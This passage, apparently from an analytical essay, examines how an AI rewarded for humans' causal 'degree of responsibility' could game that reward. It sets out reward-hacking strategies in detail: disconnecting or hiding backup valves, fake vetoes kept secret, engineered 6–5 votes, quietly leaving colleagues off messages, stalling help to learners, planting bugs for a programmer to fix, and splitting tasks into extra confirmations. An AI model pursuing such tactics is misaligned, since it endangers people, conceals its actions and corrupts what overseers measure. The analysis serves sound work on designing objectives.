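$$0.9 + 0.9\lambda > 0.99975 + 0.316\lambda, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > \frac{0.09975}{0.584} \approx 0.17.$$

In the earlier machine repair example, success was worth 10, and the AI preferred coaching to doing the job alone only if $\lambda$ exceeded 2.5. With success worth 1, that threshold is 0.25. So a weight just large enough to get the coaching the designer wanted is more than large enough to make the AI remove the valves.

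An AI that can remove the valves one at a time will start removing them at a much lower weight. The last column of the table gives the weight above which the AI gains by removing one more valve.

| Automatic valves | Chance of success | Human's expected score | Removing one more pays if $\lambda$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9999875 | 0.237 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.99975 | 0.316 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.473 | 0.22 |
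| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | – |

With two valves and $\lambda = 0.1$, the AI disconnects one and keeps the other, which makes leaks 20 times as likely. The thresholds fall so fast because each extra valve guards against a much rarer event than the one before, but still lowers the operator's score by a fair amount. An AI therefore has most reason to start removing protection in the best-protected systems.

The thresholds rise with the cost of failure. If a leak does damage worth $C$, on top of the lost value of success, the threshold for removing both valves becomes

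$$\lambda^* \approx 0.17\,(1 + C).$$

The threshold is about 1.9 for $C = 10$ and about 17 for $C = 100$, so with a moderate $\lambda$, an AI that correctly values a disaster will leave the valves alone. But the AI acts on the losses recorded in $V$, which may differ from the real ones. If the designer records a leak as a failed task worth 0, when it really causes a loss of 100, the threshold is still 0.17. A designer can easily leave out damage to neighbours or damage that appears years later. A designer who uses one $\lambda$ for many tasks also has to worry about low-stakes tasks, where removing backups reduces $V$ only slightly and many small failures may add up.

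The example may overstate how much the backups help, because real backups seldom fail independently. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the standard calculation that if one inspector finds 70% of faults, two independent inspectors find 91% and three find 97.3%. She warns, however, that people who check the same thing are rarely independent. Suppose the two automatic valves share a power supply and always fail together. Success with all three valves is then 0.995, so disconnecting the pair makes failure 20 times as likely, rather than 400 times. The threshold for disconnecting them barely changes, though, from 0.171 to 0.167. The operator's own reliability matters far more. If the operator succeeds 99% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.016, because the AI then gives up very little value by relying on the operator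 alone.

The AI could remove backups without sabotage, by putting off a maintenance visit, not reporting a failed sensor, or recommending a plant design with one valve instead of three. Such omissions are hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-cutting, and they raise the score as much as sabotage would, unless the designer's objective ignores the AI's own effect on backups.

### Backups and human diligence

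The calculation also takes the operator's 0.9 as fixed, whereas people may try harder when nobody is there to catch their mistakes. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when someone puts less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for it in human-robot teams. They had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were reliable until the last of four rounds, when it missed five defects. People working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, against 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups looked over almost all of each board, so those working after the robot were probably paying less attention.

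This is about the best argument for removing a backup, but the numbers don't support removing it. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if people left its correct marks in place, robot and human together found about 98%. People working alone found 84% of the five difficult defects the robot missed. If they did about as well on the rest, the team did far better than people alone, even with the loafing.

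In the circuit-board experiment, people working alone missed about half as many of the five defects as people teamed with a robot. Suppose the operator's failure rate also halved, from 10% to 5%, once the automatic valves were removed. Leaks would still be 200 times as likely as with all three valves. But the extra care makes removing the automatic valves more attractive under $J$, lowering the threshold from 0.17 to about 0.08.

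People can be led to put in more effort without removing the backup. In Cymek's experiments, pairs of people searched images for rare targets, much as two radiologists read the same mammogram. When the second inspector could see the first one's marks, the second spent less time searching. When the marks were hidden, neither inspector showed any sign of loafing. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both versions. A plant could likewise hide from the operator whether the automatic valves have closed until the operator has acted. This would not raise the operator's degree of responsibility, which is still 1/3 when all three valves close.

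### Engineered narrow votes

In a vote, an AI can sometimes raise the human's score without lowering the value $V$. Suppose a human and ten AI sub-agents, which the main AI controls, vote on whether to adopt a plan. All eleven vote yes, and the human's score is 1/6, as in Chockler and Halpern's election. If the AI tells five of the sub-agents to vote no, the plan passes 6–5 and the human scores 1. The plan is the same, so $V$ doesn't change, and $J$ rises by $5\lambda/6$, which is a gain for any positive $\lambda$. The AI has no reason to stop halfway, because each switch raises the human's score, from 1/6 to 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1. The fifth switch adds more than the first four together.

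In one respect the human does gain something real. At 11–0, a no from the human would have changed nothing, while at 6–5 it would have sunk the plan. If the AI always split its sub-agents evenly and explained the issue properly, it would be handing over the decision, which may be what the designer wanted. But that has a price, because the vote would no longer combine eleven opinions. If each voter is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of eleven is right 98.8% of the time. A human with the casting vote is right 80% of the time. (Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real difference would be smaller.)

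An AI maximising $J$ can avoid most of this drawback by guessing how the human will vote, which earlier messages will often make fairly obvious. When the AI expects the human to agree with its sub-agents, it splits them five to five, which gives the human the casting vote. When it expects disagreement, it lets all ten vote as they see fit, and they outvote the human. In a hundred such votes, the human might score 1 on ninety of them and 0 on the other ten without having changed any result.

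The vote count also becomes misleading. Anyone who later reads that the plan passed 6–5 will assume there were serious objections, when all ten sub-agents favoured it. And if one yes vote turns out to be invalid, the plan no longer has a majority, whereas with the 11–0 result it would have kept its majority even if five votes were invalid.

### Colleagues and other sources of help

Most assistants work for one person at a time, so a designer might count only that user's score. Other people are then backups in the same sense as the valves. Suppose a user and two colleagues each check a contract and all find the same error. The user's degree of responsibility for the correction is 1/3, but it would have been 1 if the AI had sent the draft only to the user. An assistant that manages someone's email and calendar has many chances to exclude others. It can leave a colleague off a message, book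 a meeting for a day when the colleague is away, or not mention that a coworker solved the same problem last year. People rarely find out about an email they didn't get, so this can be harder to detect than disconnecting a valve, which may set off an alarm. Books, helplines and rival AI systems are also alternative causes, so the AI has a reason to keep the user away from them too.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They built small grid worlds in which a user and a bystander walk to their own goals while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment (influence over what happens later) or to infer the user's goal and help with that. In 27% to 96% of the layouts, the trained assistants left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted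 at random. The percentage depended on what the assistants could do and how they had been trained.

The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined closely, it froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Other assistants stood on the bystander's goal, or left a bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The percentages are weak evidence about offices, because people easily get in each other's way in such tiny worlds and any drop in empowerment counted. None of the assistants was rewarded for the bystander's loss, which was a side effect of helping the user. Under a responsibility reward that counts only one user, by contrast, the other person's contribution directly lowers the score, so the AI gains by reducing it.

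An AI might also draw people away from other helpers without blocking anyone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, in which some discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views and others with a neutral one. Users of the affirming AI still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate study with a single conversation, users of the affirming AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough. The effects are small, and nobody had trained these systems to isolate anyone. But suppose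 a friend's phone call would have settled a dispute just as well as the user's own letter. An AI that leaves the user feeling no need to call the friend has then raised the user's score.

Developers already treat some of this as a fault. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) lists exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships among the patterns the company tries to detect. OpenAI also trains its models to encourage contact with other people. Rewarding a model for a single user's responsibility would work against that training.

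An obvious remedy is to add up everyone's scores. This works well for parallel causes. If $n$ people each do enough on their own to produce the outcome, each scores $1/n$ and the total is 1. With three people who each find the error 90% of the time, the expected total is 0.999. With one such person it is 0.9, so the AI now gains by bringing colleagues in. But the total is higher still if everyone is necessary. Suppose the AI requires all three people to find the error and sign off before the correction goes through. The chance of success falls to 0.729, but each person scores 1 for every success, so the expected total is 2.187. Requiring all three signatures therefore earns the AI more reward once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.23.

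Yang and colleagues tried a similar remedy with empowerment, training the assistant to increase the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one improved the bystander's position in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They also point out that nobody has a principled way to choose how much weight each person should get when one person's gain is another's loss.

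### The tutor who withholds an answer

Good teachers often remove backups. For example, a pupil asks for the answer to an algebra problem, and a tutor who knows it gives a hint instead. If the outcome is "the worksheet has the right answer on it", either the tutor's answer or the pupil's own work would have been enough. By withholding the answer, the tutor raises the pupil's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1. In the causal model, this looks the same as disconnecting a valve.

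There is good evidence that withholding answers can help students. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports an experiment in three grades, in which students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse once they had to work alone. A second group used a version that had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. That group did 127% better in practice, and the later harm largely disappeared.

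The pupil and the school want the pupil to be able to do algebra. A completed worksheet has little value in itself, and the chatbot's answer doesn't teach the pupil algebra, so the tutor has removed a backup for the worksheet but not for the learning. An automatic valve, by contrast, produces the dry floor that people want from it. Before treating a removal as legitimate, one should therefore ask whether the thing removed would have brought about the result people need.

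Operators need practice too, and a plant manager could fairly object that they won't get it if the automatic valves always save them. But a pupil who gives a wrong answer only loses a mark, and the teacher can correct the mistake the next day, whereas a leak may flood a building full of people who never agreed to be put at risk for an operator's training. Operators can also practice in a simulator while the real valves stay connected.

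It also matters whether people agree to have help withheld. In a survey of 330 students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3% wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer when they were stuck, and 54.9% wrote that it should never give the answer directly. But students may not act on that preference. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off such restrictions when they could. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its AI to behave, suggests a way to handle this conflict by accepting the kinds of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, in which case the AI should supply it. If the person has said that they want to improve, the AI has a reason to hold back.

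Sabotage usually also involves concealment. A tutor who says "I'm not going to tell you, but try factorising" is openly withholding the answer, so the pupil can look in the textbook or ask a friend. Anthropic asks its AI to be similarly open by telling users what it can't help with, so that they can go elsewhere, and not to give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. A tutor who pretended not to know the answer, or hid the textbook, would be sabotaging the pupil even if the pupil learned more as a result. The AI that quietly leaves a colleague off an email is also concealing what it has done.

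Finally, a good tutor gives more help when the pupil is really stuck. Educational researchers call the problem of when to help the *assistance dilemma* (Koedinger and Aleven, 2007, cited in *AI Assistants Overassist*, 2026). Helping too early prevents useful struggle, and helping too late leaves the pupil frustrated and stuck. Banning direct answers doesn't solve this problem. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) took 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck and simulated how different tutors would respond. An ordinary AI tutor gave away the answer in 50.7% of cases, while one instructed not to give direct answers asked another question every time.

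Hou and colleagues built a tutor that does adjust. It first asks the learner to make a decision, then gives a specific hint, then a contrasting example. After a fixed number of attempts, it supplies that one decision and moves on. When the learner makes progress, it goes back to the lightest kind of help. In a study of 131 adults writing short Python programs, they compared it with a tutor that only asked questions and with an unrestricted assistant. The adjusting tutor required as much of the learners' own judgment as the question-only tutor did, and frustrated them less. The study didn't compare how much people learned.

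An AI maximising $J$ would have a reason to avoid the step where this tutor concedes. If the tutor supplies the decision, the learner is no longer responsible for it, and the AI loses up to $\lambda$. If it holds out for one more attempt and the learner succeeds, the AI collects the full reward. The larger $\lambda$ is, the longer it pays to leave the learner stuck. (Until it concedes, the tutor's answer is a backup that waits, and an AI can also raise the score by hiding one of those.)

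## Hidden backups and staged rescues

A backup lowers the human's score only if it acts. Suppose an AI rewires the two automatic valves so that they close only when the operator has failed to. They are now standby backups. When the operator closes the valve, the automatic ones stay open and the operator scores 1 instead of 1/3, although the leak would almost certainly have stopped anyway. (The calculations for valves, reports and software here come from no published source.)

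### Why an unused backup costs nothing

Consider a single standby valve. Let $H = 1$ if the operator closes the valve, $R = 1$ if the automatic valve is ready, $B = 1$ if the automatic valve closes, and $S = 1$ if the leak stops. Then

$$B = (1 - H) \times R, \qquad S = \max(H, B).$$

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, apply the same equations to an assassin who poisons a drink while another assassin waits in case the poisoner backs out. When the operator does the job, $H$, $R$ and $S$ are 1 and $B$ is 0. The conditions for an actual cause work out as follows:

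- **AC1** holds, because the operator closed the valve and the leak stopped.
- **AC2(a)** requires a contingency under which the leak continues if the operator does nothing. If one changes only $H$, the automatic valve closes and the leak stops, so the operator's act is not a but-for cause. But if $B$ stays at 0 while $H$ becomes 0, the leak continues.
- **AC2(b)** holds because the contingency leaves $B$ at its real value, and with the operator's act in place the leak really did stop.
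- **AC3** holds because the cause is a single variable.

Since $B$ was already 0, the contingency changes nothing, so $k = 0$ and the operator scores 1. With a parallel valve, $B$ would have been 1, the contingency would have had to change it to 0, and the operator would have scored 1/2.

The automatic valve's readiness, $R$, is not a cause of the leak stopping. Whether the leak stops depends on $R$ only if the operator does nothing. Condition (b) then requires the leak to stop even with $B$ set back to 0, but in that case the leak continues. An AI can therefore make an outcome almost certain while the human gets a full score and the AI's preparations score 0. Switching to Halpern's 2015 definition doesn't help, because it still allows a contingency to hold a variable at its real value.

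Suzy's score of 1 also came from holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. Chockler and Halpern's doubt about her case applies here too, since the contingency involves a valve that is ready and needed but doesn't close. If the designer excludes such settings, the contingency has to make the valve unready instead, which changes $R$ from 1 to 0 and lowers the operator's score to 1/2. Leaving $B$ out of the model has the same effect. But the exclusion is harder to defend for valves than for rocks, because each automatic valve in the example sticks one time in 20, whereas Billy is assumed never to miss.

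A short delay can therefore raise the score a lot. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws: Billy has already broken the bottle, he throws so hard that both rocks hit together, his rock arrives after hers, or he doesn't throw. Her degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8. If Billy's hard throw also arrived a moment late, the average would rise to 3/4 without any change in what Suzy does. If the imaginary miss is ruled out, the average is 1/2 with or without the delay.

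### Three scores for one act

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies teams whose members act over several steps, each with only partial information. It restates Chockler and Halpern's measure as $m/n$, where $n$ is the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, and $m$ is the number of actions in the cause taken by the person being scored. This version counts every action in the contingency, even one that the contingency leaves unchanged. For the operator with one standby valve, the cause contains one action and the contingency another, so the score is 1/2, compared with 0 under a plain but-for test.

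| Situation when the operator acts | Chockler and Halpern | Triantafyllou and colleagues, $m/n$ | But-for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One parallel backup, which also acts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One standby backup, unused | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

With the operator and two standby valves from the leak example, the chance of success is still 0.99975. The operator's expected score is 0.9 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, about 0.316 under $m/n$, and only 0.00225 under the but-for test. The last figure is the amount the operator adds to the chance of success, which would be 0.9975 with the two valves alone.

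Chockler and Halpern's score of 0.9 is a fair measure of who stopped the leak, because the operator closes the valve nine times in ten. The but-for score is closer to what a designer needs if the aim is for people to have control, but it also gives the AI more reason to remove the standby valves. Under the but-for test, disconnecting both benefits the AI once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.11, compared with 0.17 under $m/n$. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the operator's expected score is 0.9 with or without the standby valves, so the AI never benefits from disconnecting them.

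Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider whether an agent that holds back has helped to cause the result. In their example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes a chance unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it the first time, leaves it alone the second, and the victim dies. A but-for test that allows sets of actions counts the poisoning and the later restraint together as the cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the assassin held back only because the poison was already there. Under their *counterfactual eligibility* property, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined situation as in the real one. An AI that leaves a valve open because the operator has closed another one therefore can't claim part of the credit for its restraint.

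The $m/n$ score also depends on the assassin's plans. The score for the murder is 1/2 if the assassin would have tried again and 1 if the assassin would have given up. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose measures that don't count a person's own actions in the contingency, which gives 1 in both cases. This makes sense for the operator, because someone who would have noticed their own slip and closed the valve a minute later is no less in control. An AI that would have closed it for them still lowers the score.

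### Slips and refusals

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, putting the valves on standby gives $J = 0.99975 + 0.9\lambda$. This is about $0.584\lambda$ higher than running them in parallel and, for any $\lambda$, 0.09975 higher than disconnecting them. An AI that can put the valves on standby therefore has no reason to disconnect them.

The result can be good design. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal steps in only if the learner doesn't brake, so the learner gets practice and nobody gets hurt. Similarly, an operator who dozes off or misreads a dial is better off with a delayed automatic valve than with none. But water escapes during the delay. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the AI would accept extra damage of nearly 0.6 in each leak the operator misses, when stopping a leak is worth 1.

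But the equation $B = (1 - H) \times R$ doesn't distinguish an operator who fails to close the valve from one who decides not to, perhaps because closing it would cut off the cooling water to a furnace. If the automatic valve closes anyway, the operator never had a choice, yet still scores 1 whenever the operator's decision happens to match what the machine does.

Suppose that, in the "send" button example, the AI sends the report an hour later if the human hasn't pressed the button, even if the human has said no. The human still presses it 99% of the time, but the report now always goes out, so $J = 10 + 0.99\lambda$. For any positive $\lambda$, this fake veto scores higher than the AI sending the report itself (10) or giving the human a real veto ($9.9 + 0.99\lambda$). This assumes that $V$ treats a refused report as a lost 10. If $V$ counts the harm from bad reports, and the AI believes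 that the human's refusals are usually right, overriding them lowers the expected $V$.

The AI also has a reason to keep the arrangement secret, because many people will stop pressing the key if they discover that the report goes out regardless. If the share who press it falls to half, $J$ falls to $10 + 0.5\lambda$, so secrecy adds $0.49\lambda$. A designer has to look at what happens after a clear refusal to tell the helpful version from the fake one, and clear refusals may be so rare that the ordinary records contain none.

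### Rescues from nothing

An AI can also raise the score by giving people something to prevent. Philosophers usually call the standard example *bogus prevention*. An assassin plans to poison a victim's coffee but decides not to. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and lives. Most people would say the antidote did nothing.

Under the original definition, however, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because if the coffee had contained poison, the victim would have lived only with the antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock note that the equations are the same as for the dry forest, with "no poison" and "antidote" in place of lightning and match. Only one variable has to change to make survival depend on the antidote, so the bodyguard scores 1/2 even though he prevented nothing. The 2015 definition is stricter here and counts the antidote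 only as part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

Halpern and Hitchcock also describe a repair that needs no new theory. The modeller adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Its actual value is 0 because there was no poison. Condition (b) then requires the victim to survive poisoned coffee with that variable put back to 0. That condition fails, so the antidote is no longer a cause. This corrects the bodyguard's score, but it gives anyone trying to raise that score more reason to use real poison. Adding poison now raises the score from 0 to 1, instead of from 1/2 to 1.

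In a nastier version, two bodyguards conspire to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in the drink, and the other adds poison only after the antidote is in. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim would have lived. But with the poison held fixed, removing the antidote kills the victim. No other variable has to change, so the antidote scores 1. Halpern tells the story with an assassin who may want to make the bodyguard look good. He concedes that all three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause.

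This staged rescue has the same structure as the standby valve. The absence of poison serves as the backup. It would have kept the victim alive if the bodyguard had done nothing, but it was never needed. The three scores are therefore also the same: 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, 1/2 under $m/n$, and 0 under the but-for test.

An AI that helps write software could do something similar. Suppose it can finish a program worth 10 by itself, which gives $J = 10$. It might instead plant a bug that the programmer finds and fixes 90% of the time. Then $J = 9 + 0.9\lambda$, which exceeds 10 once $\lambda$ passes about 1.1. Or suppose the programmer adds a check for malformed input 90% of the time. The AI could copy the bodyguards by waiting until the check is in place and then sending the program malformed input. The check catches it, the program works, and $J = 10 + 0.9\lambda$. This doesn't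 put the program at risk, so it raises $J$ for any positive $\lambda$.

A but-for score would remove the gain from the staged version, because without the check there would have been no malformed input. But the AI would still gain from planting the bug in the program, since the programmer's fix would then be necessary and score 1 on all three measures. If $\lambda$ is large enough, switching to the but-for test may therefore push the AI from a harmless pretence to real sabotage.

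People sometimes have good reason to create problems for one another. A flight instructor may simulate an engine failure, for example, but the pupil has signed up for training and knows that instructors do this. The responsibility score is the same whether or not anyone has agreed to the exercise.

### Excluding far-fetched contingencies

Both the bogus and the staged rescue depend on imagining something odd, such as poison appearing when nobody had a reason to add it. The normality rule, which reduced the routine keypress's score to 0, can also exclude these contingencies. It counts an imagined world only if that world is at least as normal as the real one. Halpern and Hitchcock let the modeller leave some worlds unranked against each other, so an imagined world left unranked against the real one doesn't count.

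In the bogus case, the real world contains an antidote and no poison, while the imagined world contains poison and no antidote. People don't usually put either in coffee, so each world has one unusual feature and neither ranks as more normal than the other. The imagined world is not "at least as normal" as the real one, so the antidote is not a cause. In the staged case, the imagined world has poison without an antidote, which contradicts the conspirators' plan. Halpern considers it much less normal than the real one, so the score falls from 1 to 0.

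Normality doesn't work as well for the standby valve. A world where a ready valve fails to close may be too abnormal to count. The alternative is a world where the operator does nothing and the valve isn't ready, but if operators and valves are usually reliable, that world is abnormal too. The operator then scores 0. That seems right for a fake veto, but a reliable operator with no backup would also score 0, just as a routine keypress does.

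Norms seem to influence how people judge causes. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen, leaving a receptionist with none when she needs to take a message. Only the assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same claim about the assistant −1.2. A later replication found a smaller difference in the same direction. The experiment concerns blame for breaking a rule, though, while a responsibility reward mostly concerns credit for doing something well.

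The harder problem is who decides what is normal. Suppose a neighbour doesn't water some flowers in hot weather and they die. Philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's inaction was a cause. Some say omissions are never causes, some say they always are, some say they are causes of a lesser kind, and some say it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a suitable normality ranking can produce each of these answers from the same equation. They see this as a strength because the framework can express the disagreement. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they accept that normality makes actual causation partly subjective, but say this doesn't concern them because the causal model remains objective.

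Elsewhere, Halpern suggests that frequency, morality, convention and law can limit the modeller's choice of ranking. The law, for example, sets standards for the strength of seat belts. These limits may be enough in court, where each side can attack the other's ranking. In training, however, the designer has to choose a ranking before anyone knows which cases will arise, and the AI then searches for cases where that ranking gives the wrong answer.

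Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example where normality doesn't produce a sensible answer. A bodyguard has one dose of antidote and puts it in the victim's water. The assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote there, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the bodyguard had no control over the result, since the assassin would always have chosen the other drink. Ranking worlds by normality can exclude this contingency, because a determined assassin wouldn't normally poison the drink with the antidote in it. However, the same ranking also excludes the world that makes the assassin a cause, which leaves the death without a cause.

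Their own definition requires the cause and the contingency together to contain no superfluous actions. Since changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, the bodyguard's action is excluded. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for violations of this requirement or of counterfactual eligibility changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with the largest total changes ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the measure. But the bodyguard still scores 1/2 in the staged rescue under this definition, because the victim dies only if one removes the antidote and holds the poison fixed, so neither action is superfluous.

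### Changing what is normal

If the ranking follows frequency, an AI can also use repetition to win credit for bogus rescues, much as it could for the keypress by submitting bad drafts. Suppose it sends malformed input to a program so often that such input becomes normal, while checks for it remain unusual. One day there is no malformed input, but the programmer adds a check anyway. In the simple model of bogus prevention, the imagined world with malformed input and no check is more normal than the real one. The check therefore counts as a cause of the program's working, and the programmer scores 1/2 even though the check prevented nothing. The credit lasts only until checks become routine too, because the two worlds are then unranked again.

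To restore the full score for a staged rescue, the AI has to make it normal for malformed input to arrive when there is no check. That means letting some real failures happen. The AI would benefit overall if those failures lowered $V$ by less than it later gained from the human's higher score.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a related worry, which they credit to the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, that someone could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. They suspect that a neighbour known to be unreliable may be just as guilty when a homeowner's flowers die, but that people would see the neighbour as less of a cause and assign some responsibility to the homeowner for choosing such a person. An AI that regularly left jobs undone might likewise make its own inaction seem normal and its user's choices seem more important.

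One defence is to base the normality ranking on rules instead of frequencies. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) notes that Halpern and Hitchcock's single ranking is meant to cover both statistical and normative judgments. Repetition changes only the statistics, so a rule that assistants must never introduce faults would remain in force however often an AI broke it. But such a ranking wouldn't stop an AI from planting a bug for the programmer to fix. The bug is present both in the real world, where the programmer fixes it, and in the imagined world, where the programmer doesn't, so it doesn't affect which world is more normal.

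## Splitting tasks so that small human acts count

Chockler and Halpern's score depends on counting variables, and nothing in their theory settles how many variables a piece of work contains. Writing a report can be one act or forty. An AI can therefore raise a human's score by dividing the work differently, and sometimes just by describing the same work differently. (Calculations that the text doesn't credit to a source come from no published work.)

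### Scoring people instead of acts

In most of the earlier examples the human did one thing, so the act's score could serve as the person's score. People on a team do many things. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) designed the $m/n$ score for this case in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, where they ask who is responsible when a team's plan fails. As before, $m$ is the number of the person's acts in the cause and $n$ is the number of all acts in the cause and its contingency, but here failures to act count too. If there are several causes, the person's score is the largest value of $m/n$.

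In one of their examples, a contractor has to lay cables for traffic signals before a second contractor surfaces the road. The second contractor must also do a preparatory task before the cables can go in. None of the three tasks gets done. If neither contractor was willing to work, the cause consists of three omissions, so the first contractor scores 1/3 and the second 2/3. This seems fair if the tasks are of similar size, but the formula takes the list of tasks as given. If the plan had listed the surfacing as two tasks, one for each side of the road, the scores would be 1/4 and 3/4, although neither contractor would have done any more or less.

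### Nine buttons for one job

The same formula works for successes. Suppose a human presses a button that releases a finished report, and the AI sends a command that would release it anyway. Either is enough, so

$$S = \max(H, A).$$

The report goes out unless both acts are removed. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, which Alechina and colleagues use, the two acts together form a single cause. One of them is the human's, so the human scores 1/2. The button press also scores 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, as does the match in the dry forest.

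Now the AI adds eight more buttons, each of which also releases the report, and asks the human to press all nine. The equation becomes

$$S = \max(H_1, \dots, H_9, A).$$

One would now have to remove ten acts to stop the report. Nine are the human's, so the human's $m/n$ score rises to 9/10. But each press is pivotal only if the other eight presses and the AI's command all change, so $k = 9$ and the press's own score falls to 1/10.

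| Buttons pressed | Human's $m/n$ score | Each press's own score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 99 | 99/100 | 1/100 |

Splitting one button into nine moves two versions of the measure in opposite directions. The human's control doesn't change, because the report goes out whatever they do. A designer who kept Chockler and Halpern's measure but added up the scores of a person's acts would also get 9/10. If the designer instead used the score of a single press, the AI would have a reason to merge the nine buttons into one.

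Anyone would notice nine identical buttons on a screen, but nine messages asking "Shall I go ahead?", where any yes is enough, would look more like politeness. The messages also let the AI keep its own command as a backup. In the valve example, the AI had to accept more leaks to raise the operator's score, but here $J$ rises by $0.4\lambda$ and the report is just as certain to go out.

The human's time limits the trick, if $V$ includes it. Going from $h$ buttons to $h+1$ adds

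$$\frac{h+1}{h+2} - \frac{h}{h+1} = \frac{1}{(h+1)(h+2)}$$

to the human's score. If $\lambda = 1$ and each press costs 0.01 in value, the ninth button adds 1/90 and is worth having, while the tenth adds 1/110 and is not. The AI stops at nine. (The Shapley shares that Mu and Najib use belong to people instead of acts, so extra buttons for one person wouldn't by themselves enlarge that person's share.)

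### The same ballots, four scores

In the button example, the human does more pressing, but Halpern's block-vote example shows that the score can change even when everyone's behaviour stays the same. One voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both back the winner. A candidate needs 6 of the 11 votes to win.

If neither voter may split their votes, the one with 8 votes decides whether the candidate wins. The voter with fewer votes can't change the result, so they are not a cause of it and score 0.

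If the voters can split their votes, the smaller voter still scores 1/2, because the larger voter's choice is a single variable and changing it to an even split counts as one change.

Halpern's unexplored variant, which counts the ways of becoming pivotal, gives 3/8.

A fourth model of the election has a separate variable for each of the larger voter's 8 votes. At least three of those votes have to change sides before the smaller voter is pivotal, so the score is 1/4.

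| Model of the larger block | Smaller voter's score, 8 votes to 3 | Smaller voter's score, 1,000 votes to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One variable, no splitting | 0 | 0 |
| One variable, splitting allowed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same, counting ways | 3/8 | 1/1,000 |
| One variable per vote | 1/4 | 1/501 |

The right-hand column shows that if every vote has its own variable, the smaller voter's score with splitting drops from 1/2 to 1/501, as in the 1001–0 vote. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 photographs, a human checks one, and the job is finished once 501 checks are in. The human scores 1/2 if the model represents the AI's output as one adjustable number, and 1/501 if it has a separate variable for each check.

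Counting ways makes the score proportional to the smaller voter's share, so it looks like the best of the four, but the score also depends on how finely the model divides the larger voter's options. If the larger voter could move votes only in batches of four, the other possible values would be 0 and 4. The smaller voter would be pivotal at one of these two, so the score would again be 1/2.

Halpern isn't sure that using weights to solve this problem would match how people judge responsibility. If a third voter casts 10 votes for the other candidate, the first two voters, with 8 votes and 3, win 11–10. Their candidate needed both of them, so many people would give each a full responsibility score of 1, even though one has more votes than the other.

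### Second chances and their repair

Splitting a task over time can also lower a score. The assassin's $m/n$ score for the murder was only 1/2 with a second attempt in reserve, and with three further attempts it would be 1/4. If a designer penalised an AI for its own $m/n$ score, the AI could therefore reduce its penalty by planning to repeat its mistakes.

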